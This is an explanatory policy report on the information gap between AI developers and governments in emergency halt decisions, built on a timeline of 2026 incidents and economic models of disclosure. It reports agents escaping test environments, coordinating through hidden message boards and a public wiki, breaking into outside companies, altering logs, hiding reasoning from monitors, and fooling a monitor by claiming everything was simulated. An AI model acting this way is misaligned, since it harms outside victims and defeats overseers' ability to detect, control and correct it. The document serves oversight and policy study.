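# Information asymmetry between AI developers and governments in emergency halt decisions

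## Who can stop an AI system, and who knows that it should be stopped?

An emergency halt is a decision to stop an AI model, wholly or in part, for as long as it takes to find out how dangerous it is. The company that trained the model can stop it directly because it controls the computers the model runs on. A government can order the company to stop it, whether or not the company agrees. But the company is usually the first to see that a model is behaving dangerously, and sometimes the only one, so the government may not know that a halt is needed. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows facts that the other lacks and cannot easily check.

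### What there is to stop

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. They write text and software, and when a company connects them to tools, they work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer and choosing each step themselves. Developers are the companies that train and run these models. A halt means something different in each of the three settings where a developer runs a model: training, internal use and public service.

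During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers inside it, until the model performs well. Halting at this stage means pausing the training run. An unfinished model can already do harm, because much of today's training consists of letting the model attempt tasks and rewarding success. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), described risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

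Internal use means that a developer runs a model inside the company, before or without releasing it to the public. Staff use it to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. This stage can last weeks or months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, and Anthropic ran an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026).

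Definitions of internal deployment differ. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) counts only systems that nobody outside the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does privileged work in the laboratory, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. The difference matters for a halt because an order that withdraws a model from customers does not stop a copy of the same model that is rewriting the company's training code.

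A model in internal use can be more dangerous than one on sale. Delaney and colleagues point out that it may have access to training infrastructure, security controls and its own weights. Staff also sometimes run "helpful-only" versions without the usual safety filters. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Halting internal use means cutting off the company's own staff and agents, so the company loses work, but outsiders probably notice nothing.

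When a developer offers a model to the public through an app or a programming interface, everyone notices a halt at once. Halts can also be partial. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*Beijing Business Today*) reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that when OpenAI paused work on its newest models in September 2026, it stopped training them, evaluating them and running them with tools, but kept ChatGPT and its public interface running.

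How much a halt can achieve depends on where the copies of the model are. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, observes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips can run on a few, and that weights are files (about a terabyte for the top openly published models). Barnett concludes that governments can stop training far more easily than they can stop people running an existing model, and that a state may never be able to prove to other states that it has deleted every copy. The argument concerns rival states that do not trust each other. It is easier for one government to halt one company's model, as long as every copy is on machines the company controls. Once the company has published the weights or someone has stolen them, the company can no longer shut down every copy.

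### Why the developer sees first and the state compels

Developers keep the logs, run the tests and have the unreleased models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, treats this imbalance as a policy problem separate from the gaps in the science. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the models did on internal tests. They keep much of this private, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Outsiders cannot close the gap through effort alone, because building a comparable model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

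In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability in the company's own safety policy. OpenAI had this evidence before the public did, and the public learned of it because the company published it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

Kwon and Casper list user reports, researchers' analyses, media coverage and the scrutiny of competitors as sources of information for outsiders about a model in public use. Internal use produces none of these signals, so the company decides when information comes out.

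The usual argument against leaving the decision to the developer, despite its greater knowledge, is that a halt costs the developer money, while other people would suffer much of the harm if the system kept running. Bengio and colleagues class this as a market failure, and add that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Employees with direct knowledge of the unreleased models told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Somebody therefore needs the legal power to stop a model against its developer's wishes.

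Legal power over an AI company does not guarantee that a government has the information it needs to use that power. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem with models in internal use. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under its authority, then demands information, judges whether the company has complied, and enforces the rules. But to establish its authority over an internal model, the regulator needs to know how much computing power went into it, what it can do and what the company uses it for, and it may demand those facts only after establishing its authority. Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 that would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights. This is close to the fullest access possible, but it is of little use to an official who does not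 know which company to ask or which model to ask about.

A government can also have information that the developer lacks. In June 2026, a government ordered Anthropic to halt based on evidence the company had not seen.

### Hidden facts and hidden conduct

Economists who study insurance distinguish between two things an insurer cannot see: hidden facts, such as a driver's poor eyesight, and hidden conduct, such as how carefully the driver drives. When a government deals with an AI developer, the hidden facts are what the model did, including which systems it entered, what it copied, and whether it is still doing so. The hidden conduct is how hard the developer tried to find out what the model did.

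A company can report facts more easily than it can convey its conduct, because "we found nothing" reads the same whether the company searched for a month or an afternoon. Several of the disclosures that Charnock and colleagues want from developers are about conduct, including what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, whether the company has tried to make the model fool its monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees worrying behaviour. An official who knew these things would know how much weight to put on a clean report.

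### From event to halt

An incident is an event in which a model did harm or acted outside what it was authorised to do. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not, for instance because a network filter blocked an agent's attempt to reach an outside server. Between an incident and a halt that a government orders lie six delays, and the time the model goes on running is their sum:

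*time to halt = detection + escalation + notice + assessment + order + execution*

Detection is the time from the event to the developer's discovery of it. Escalation is the time the news takes to get from the engineer who saw the alert to someone authorized to speak for the company. Notice is the time the company then takes to tell the government. Escalation and notice together make up the notification lag. After the government is told, officials assess the information, someone with authority issues an order, and the company carries it out.

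Suppose an AI agent that a developer uses internally gets out of its test environment and starts using a stolen password on another firm's servers. The developer notices after 40 hours. Its managers and lawyers argue for 20 hours, then take 60 more to send the government a careful letter. Officials who have never seen the system need 30 hours to understand the letter, the order takes another 12, and shutting down every running copy takes 6. The shutdown is complete 168 hours, or one week, after the agent got out. The table compares this invented case with three remedies, each applied alone.

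| Delay (hours) | No remedy | Duty to notify within 24 hours of discovery | Government examiner inside the company | Developer halts first, reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Escalation | 20 | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| Notice | 60 | 12 | 0 | after the halt |
| Assessment | 30 | 30 | 12 | after the halt |
| Order | 12 | 12 | 12 | none needed |
| Execution | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
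| **Total** | **168** | **112** | **74** | **66** |

A duty to notify shortens the time spent on escalation and notice, but not the other delays before a halt. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, after which the agency would coordinate any containment. Because the 24 hours start at discovery, a developer that is slow to discover an incident would not miss the deadline.

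An embedded examiner, a government official stationed inside the company with the right to see its work, learns of a problem almost as soon as the staff do. The examiner also shortens the assessment, because they already know the systems and can open the logs.

Halting first removes the notice, assessment and order steps from the total. Those steps still happen after the model has stopped, and they determine when it may restart. The 20 hours of escalation remain unless the company lets the engineer on call stop the model without asking anyone. If that took one hour, the total would fall to 47 hours. All of this assumes that the developer wants to stop the model. If it does not, the times in the last column don't apply, and only the government's slower route remains.

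Better monitoring would shorten the 40 hours in the table's first row, which none of the three remedies does. In the September case that led to OpenAI's pause, 北京商报 reported that the company's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. Replacing the 40 hours with 18 minutes would cut every total in the table by nearly 40 hours, bringing the halt-first column to about 26 hours. This reduction would apply only to problems the monitor was built to detect.

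### Three layers of ignorance

The gap between developer and government has three layers, and they call for different remedies.

The top layer, which is large, consists of what the developer knows and has not disclosed. In September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had bypassed guardrails, escaped test environments or done something similar. Many of these episodes were not yet public. The count probably overstates the problem, because it includes failed attempts and tests in which the company deliberately provoked the model, and most of the episodes had caused no known harm. Developers also carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many episodes. Anthropic's Opus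 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of one deliberately adversarial test, and at that rate a million runs would produce 15,000 episodes. Still, separating the serious episodes from the harmless ones requires records that the developers hold. Reporting duties are aimed at this layer, which appears as notification lag in the chain of delays.

A developer may also lack information that it could find but has not looked for. The delay in this case is detection lag, caused by the developer's conduct. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three escapes; two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to 北京商报. The evidence was already in the logs. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risk does not show that the risk is low, since the result depends on who the testers are, how many rounds of attack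 they try and which tools they give the model. A duty to report what a company knows does not make it look for more, and may give it a reason to know less. It might help if someone inside the company had a right to look for such evidence.

The hardest problems to act on are those nobody can yet detect. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers often cannot trace why a model produced a given output, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two. In experiments, some have deliberately underperformed. The AI Security Institute found in its own testing that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). People familiar with the most advanced internal models told Mills in November that some of these models hide their reasoning or write out a cover story for the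 monitors. The developer knows no more about these problems than the government does, so even an examiner with full access would find nothing, and there is no limit to how long detection could take. The remaining options are research into better detection or a willingness to halt a system on suspicion, before anyone has proof.

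## How long did it take developers and governments to learn of the incidents of 2026?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of cases in which their models had acted on other people's systems without permission. The dates allow estimates of two of the delays described above, detection lag and notification lag. For break-ins, detection lag was usually longer than notification lag, often by months. When staff noticed strange behaviour early but did not treat it as an emergency, most of the delay came after they had noticed it.

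### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that during a cybersecurity test its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August, lists dates starting more than ten weeks before that announcement.

In May, OpenAI was training several research models, many of them in environments meant to block internet access and contact between agents. On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplies software packages. Others found such notes and began to answer them, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the open internet. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the internet access.

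A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test who were using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI lifted this partial halt within two days, resuming testing on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet and rebuilt the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

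The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, much of it within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the incident. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company wrote that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes, but did not know whose agents they were. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether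 OpenAI's data was affected.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its own network. The next day, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the attack. The name of OpenAI's server also appeared in Hugging Face's records. By this account, the alert came eight days after the intrusion began, and OpenAI understood what had happened a day later. The alert was also partly luck, because it concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of the break-in at Hugging Face.

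Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* gives an earlier date, citing two people who told Reuters that OpenAI realised on 16 July that its agent was responsible, after reading Hugging Face's post. In both accounts, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack. For several days, the government knew that an AI system had broken into a company but not whose system it was, while OpenAI had the logs that could have shown this.

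It is less clear when OpenAI told the government. A White House official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The official did not give the date or name who had briefed him. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked OpenAI in August whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any government agency. He wrote back on 2 September that the company's response named none.

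OpenAI also took longer to stop the model than one might expect, given that it controls its own computers. It began shutting down the test runs after the alert on 19 July and blocked the test entirely on the 20th. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, and on the 25th it stopped all training and use of the model most responsible. On the 29th, ten days after the alert, it found another version from the same family still running and shut it down.

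Two outside organisations investigated the agents' behaviour: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. According to Casar's summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Some faked records of their actions or tried to alter logs, and none alerted a human. The investigators had six days of supervised access, covering only 26 June to 13 July, so they could not check what OpenAI's staff saw in May. Knowing what staff saw then matters most for judging whether the company could have stopped the agents in time, but the May dates come only from OpenAI.

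### How Anthropic found four break-ins in its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 23 July it began reviewing transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which the company thought its Claude models could have reached the internet.

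It found three incidents. In each, the model's exercise was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. The models broke into the real systems of three organisations. One model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Another published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 outside machines before the host site's security systems removed it about an hour later.

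Anthropic moved quickly once it started looking. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day and had identified all three incidents by the second. It told Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, and published on 30 July. But the earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been in the company's files for about three months. Casar (2026) observed in a letter to the company that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

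*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time but mostly used automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events, and the three incidents involved only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read one run in ten, chosen at random, would have had a 47% chance of picking at least one of the six. For a reviewer who read one in a hundred, the chance would have been 6%. Either reviewer would still have had to recognise what the transcript showed.

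The July search also missed a case. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had used AI agents for the July search because there were too many transcripts to read and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search left out a batch of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found the batch in August while preparing material for METR to examine. The missed case shows that even an honest and fairly large search can miss incidents if its list of what to search is incomplete, and that preparing files for an outsider can expose a gap in the list.

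Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments, agents working for other agents, and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

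Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models read the evidence selectively, in ways that let them carry on, and it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It attributed the earlier account partly to the hurry to disclose. An official deciding in early August whether to halt these models would have relied on the milder July account.

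METR's inquiry at Anthropic has broader terms than the one at OpenAI. The eight-week agreement, which can be extended, lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with METR's investigators. METR can ask employees who noticed what and when, which transcripts alone would probably not reveal.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

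Anthropic found more cases within weeks of the 481-million-transcript scan. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the company had discovered incidents of this kind in late September. On 8 October, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of the applications, and an official said none of its systems had been compromised. In response, the White House declared such notification mandatory for all AI companies.

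In the other case, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder in July, through a public website that collects information on such cases. Police, relaying Anthropic's account, said the model had been running a test that involved randomly selected websites. The authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Most of that delay may have come before Anthropic knew about the tip. If it found the tip in late September, along with the visa applications, an immediate report would have reached the police only a week or two sooner.

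These finds make the big scan's result less reassuring, though they don't contradict it. The visa application in May and the police tip in July both happened before Anthropic published the scan's results. Those transcripts may not have been among the 481 million, or the scan may have flagged them and the company judged them less serious than a break-in. The scan may also have missed them, because filling in a public form leaves few of the traces that an intrusion does, and a search designed around one kind of incident can easily miss another.

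The incidents with known dates are a handful out of the tens of thousands of episodes that Mills reported in September.

### The German wiki

The clearest case of a developer knowing about an incident and staying silent also involves OpenAI. In May and June, its agents passed messages to one another through DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit. According to tbreak's summary of the researchers' report, the agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May. In June they began pooling answers and sharing ways around their restrictions.

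Outsiders exposed the hijacking of a German wiki. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd told Reuters that they found more than 15,000 edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI activity. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September. Its leaders had known about it for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

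OpenAI said it had classed the episode as misalignment, meaning a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend, and had already disclosed similar behaviour. It had treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. The company added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour short of a conventional breach, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports. By 7 September OpenAI had sent the European Commission an incident report, but the Commission's spokesman would not say when. OpenAI could therefore have taken anywhere from a few days to several weeks to notify the Commission.

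### A case the government saw first

On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own cybersecurity testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and had not told it to stay offline, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute's researchers were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

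In this incident the government knew more than the developer, which is the reverse of the usual situation. The government had the transcripts, and Anthropic said that it looked forward to working with the institute to learn more. Anthropic's own analysis, published in September, left this incident out, and the company planned to assess the transcripts later. A government can therefore learn of an incident first when it runs the model itself. But the institute saw this incident because it had set up the test, and it had no comparable view of the training runs and internal tests in which the other incidents took place.

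### Which delay was longer?

The table compares the cases. It gives the lag as a range where only the month of an event is public, and "late September" means September 21 to 30. Where the date of notice to a government is unknown, the publication date sets an upper limit on the lag, since officials can read a public announcement.

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Government told | Published | Detection lag | Notification lag |
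|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet during training | 26 May | Late May, by one team | Unknown | 26 August | Days at most | Unknown, at most about 92 days |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | 20 July | Unknown (White House adviser briefed by 23 July) | 21 July | 9 days | Unknown, at most 1 day |
| OpenAI agents use the German wiki | From 24 May | Unknown, weeks before 5 September | By 7 September | 4 September | Unknown | Unknown |
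| Three Anthropic break-ins | From April | 24 July | Unknown | 30 July | 85–114 days for the earliest | Unknown, at most 6 days |
| Fourth Anthropic break-in | January | August | Unknown | 9 September | 182–242 days | Unknown, at most 39 days |
| One visa application | May | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | 113–152 days | 8–17 days |
| Nineteen visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | 21–60 days | 8–17 days |
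| False police tip | July | Unknown | Unknown | 9 October | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5 in UK government test | Unknown | Learned from the government | Government found it | 4 August | Unknown | None |

Five of the nine rows allow a comparison between the detection and notification lags, and detection took longer in all five. The gap is widest for the January break-in, which took Anthropic at least six months to find and at most 39 days to publish. The Hugging Face case is the least certain. If Reuters' sources are right that OpenAI knew on 16 July, detection took five days and notification up to five more, so the two lags could be equal.

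A strict reporting deadline would have done little about most of the break-ins. If Anthropic had been required to tell a government within 24 hours of finding the April incident, the government would have heard in late July, a few days before the incident became public. Continuous monitoring would have revealed it months earlier. Anthropic says that monitors it has since built, which block an action before it takes effect, reliably catch this kind of behaviour. OpenAI found that the automated review it uses in its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. Both companies had switched off some safeguards during testing to measure what the models could do, but they could have kept monitoring the models without blocking their actions.

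A separate case at Anthropic fits the same pattern, though it involved people misusing models. Contractors used models outside their assigned work through an access route that stayed open for several weeks. An outsider tipped off the company in April, and it contained the problem within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

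The first row of the table shows the opposite, and it may be the most important row for an emergency halt. An OpenAI team saw agents on the open internet in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face began, but escalation failed. In June the on-call staff had a second chance and let the test continue. A government that learned of this in May would have had time to ask questions, and perhaps to demand a halt, before any outside company was harmed. But it would have had to decide based on a report that agents had left notes on a server and got around an internet restriction, which OpenAI's own responders did not consider grounds for stopping even one test.

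Slow discovery and slow disclosure seem to go with different kinds of event. The companies publicly disclosed break-ins with an identifiable victim within days or weeks of discovery, but took months to discover some of them. When they saw misbehaviour without an obvious victim, as in late May and on the German wiki, they took weeks to tell the public, and possibly weeks to tell any government.

These figures come from a small and skewed set of cases. Nearly all the discovery dates come from the companies, which have an interest in appearing to have acted promptly. Casar asked both companies how often in the past year a model had acted outside its authorised limits and whether they had told anyone, and neither gave him a full answer. The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet. An event from August 2026 that takes eight months to discover, as the January one may have, will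 not appear in any list until April 2027. The typical detection lag is therefore probably longer than these figures show. The table also omits cases that developers found and told no one about, which makes notification look faster than it is.

### When the model suspects a test

Some dangerous tendencies may not show up in tests at all, however carefully anyone reads the transcripts. Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell a test from real use. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good results are little evidence of how it would act otherwise. Government testers and developers both face this difficulty.

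In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the real internet was a simulation and continued its attack. To find out how common this was, Anthropic built an artificial version of the exercise and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Whenever a model did harm, it had written that the situation was fake in some way. That was true in this experiment, so the results do not show what the models would do if they thought the situation was real. Anthropic also cautions that its automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates.

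The same false belief can mislead the software that monitors the model. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident through a monitor that reads transcripts after the fact, including the model's written reasoning. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated and nobody was being harmed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the model's actions and their results, it flagged about half of the actions.

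## Would a developer look for danger and report it without being made to?

Much of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 comes from the companies whose models caused them, and in most cases no law clearly required those companies to disclose it. If governments could rely on voluntary disclosure, they would have little need for reporting rules. Since about 1980, economists have studied when sellers reveal bad news about their own products. They first concluded that sellers nearly always do, but later found conditions under which sellers don't, and AI developers meet several of those conditions.

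### Why silence ought to give a company away

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of closed boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller can be vague or say nothing but cannot lie, because buyers will count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best to state the exact number.

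Economists call this unravelling. With many sellers, the one with the best product discloses its quality so that buyers don't assume it is average. That lowers the average quality among those still silent, so the next best discloses too, and so on down to the worst, whose quality buyers can infer from its silence.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data, and noted that the salesman and buyer could equally be a regulated firm and its regulator. If this held for frontier models, officials could assume the worst of any developer that kept its test results private. Every developer whose results were better than the worst case would then publish them, and a duty to report would be unnecessary.

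Milgrom stated that the result holds only if reporting costs the seller nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding. In effect, the buyer can check a seller's claim to have reported everything it knows, but an official cannot check the same claim from an AI developer.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported but doesn't learn how bad they are. A small agency facing a developer with hundreds of thousands of test runs is in a similar position.

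### When the company might not know either

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not future earnings. One explanation is that investors cannot be sure the manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

Suppose a developer that looks for danger in its model would find a level between 0 (harmless) and 100 (catastrophic), with every value equally likely. Officials know that a quarter of developers have not looked, but not which ones. A developer that has looked reports its finding if doing so makes its model seem less dangerous than silence would.

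The cut-off is 67. Developers with milder findings report them, and those with worse findings keep quiet. Half of the silent developers never looked, and their models have an average danger of 50. The other half are hiding findings that average 83. The average for all silent developers is 67, so officials who assume 67 are right on average, and no developer gains by changing its behaviour.

If *s* is the share of developers that have not looked, the cut-off is 100 / (1 + √*s*). When everyone has looked, the cut-off is 100 and the unravelling is complete. If even one developer in a hundred has not looked, it falls to 91, and the worst 9% of findings, which are the most likely to call for a halt, stay hidden.

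In June 2026, nobody outside Anthropic could have known whether the company had found the three break-ins in its logs and kept quiet, or had not found them yet.

### What it costs to tell

A company may also stay silent because disclosure would hurt it, even if officials know it has something to disclose. Some of the harm comes from rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets defenders protect themselves, for instance by patching vulnerable software. It also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, and a competitor may speed up in response. The laboratories with the most valuable leads lose the most from this, so they stay silent more often.

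In Ding's numerical illustration, advanced laboratories publish 18% of their dangerous findings and the others publish 28%. When Ding adds a confidential channel that reaches defenders but not the competitor, total reporting rises to 31% for the advanced laboratories and 33% for the others, and the chance that a public warning makes the competitor speed up falls from 61% to 8%. Some advanced laboratories now report in confidence, so a competitor that sped up after every public warning would too often be responding to a laboratory that was not ahead. Ding chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them, but the mechanism is a good reason to let developers report emergencies to a government in private.

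Simply paying laboratories to publish more warnings is less effective. In the model, higher rewards bring more warnings but also make the competitor more likely to respond to each one. Past a certain point, the accident risk is higher than it would be with no warnings.

Some evidence suggests that competitors respond this quickly. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. It is less clear whether safety warnings have the same effect. Ding notes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's April warning about Claude Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's release schedule.

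### Weighing the fine against the halt

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled people who have caused harm and can either confess and pay a certain sum or keep quiet and risk a larger one. They confess only if the certain sum is no greater than the probability of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. For an AI developer, the certain sum is mostly the commercial cost of telling, which includes the halt that may follow. The developer therefore reports if

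*qF > D*

where *q* is the chance that someone discovers the concealment, *F* is the penalty for it, and *D* is the cost of telling.

California's frontier AI law caps fines at $1 million per violation, and its heavier duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company at that threshold takes in about $1.37 million a day. If a report stopped all of its business, the company would lose revenue equal to the maximum fine for a single violation in about 17.5 hours.

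The table gives the longest halt for which reporting would still be cheaper for such a company. The third column uses the condition above, in which a company that conceals the danger avoids the halt altogether. The last column assumes that a company caught concealing the danger must pay the fine and still halt, which changes the condition to *qF > (1 − q)D*.

| Chance of discovery | Expected fine | Longest halt worth reporting | Longest halt if discovery also brings the halt |
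|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | 1.8 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 50% | $500,000 | 8.8 hours | 17.5 hours |
| 90% | $900,000 | 15.8 hours | 6.6 days |
| 100% | $1 million | 17.5 hours | Any length |

For a week-long halt, *D* is about $9.6 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $96 million to outweigh *D*. The mismatch is greater for larger companies, since a developer with a hundred times the threshold revenue earns $1 million in about ten minutes.

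This calculation probably overestimates *D*. It counts revenue rather than profit, and a halt may stop only one product while the others keep selling. Halting a model used only internally would not reduce sales in the short run, although the company may fall behind its rivals. Some reports would not lead to a halt.

It also makes *F* too small. One episode can involve several violations. Victims can sue, and there may be more of them if the company kept a dangerous model running. Customers and investors may leave a company that hid a danger, even if they would have forgiven the danger itself. Suppose concealment, if discovered, would cost the company $100 million in extra damages and lost business, on top of the fine. A 10% chance of discovery would then outweigh a week's revenue.

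For a large developer, the statutory fine adds little incentive to report, and the chance of discovery matters more. Doubling that chance doubles the expected cost of the fine, the lawsuits and the lost customers, while doubling the fine leaves the last two unchanged. Discovery is likely when a model breaks into a company with good security staff, and unlikely when the misbehaviour stays inside the developer's own network, unless an employee reports it.

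### Why a duty to tell can discourage looking

A reporting duty may discourage a company from looking for danger. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can pay to learn how harmful their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that investigates can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Mandatory disclosure removes the option to withhold, which makes investigating less valuable, so fewer firms in the model do it.

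A duty to report danger also makes firms more comfortable not knowing about it. When reporting is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent firm is hiding something, but when it is mandatory and firms obey the rule, buyers conclude that the firm doesn't know of any danger.

Both effects appear in the 100-point example. Suppose a developer wants officials to think its model is as safe as possible. When reporting is optional, officials assume a danger of 67 if the developer has not looked. If it looks, reports good results and hides bad ones, they assume an average of 44, so looking improves its standing by about 22 points. When reporting is compulsory, looking does not improve its standing on average, because officials assume 50 if it has not looked and an average of 50 if it has.

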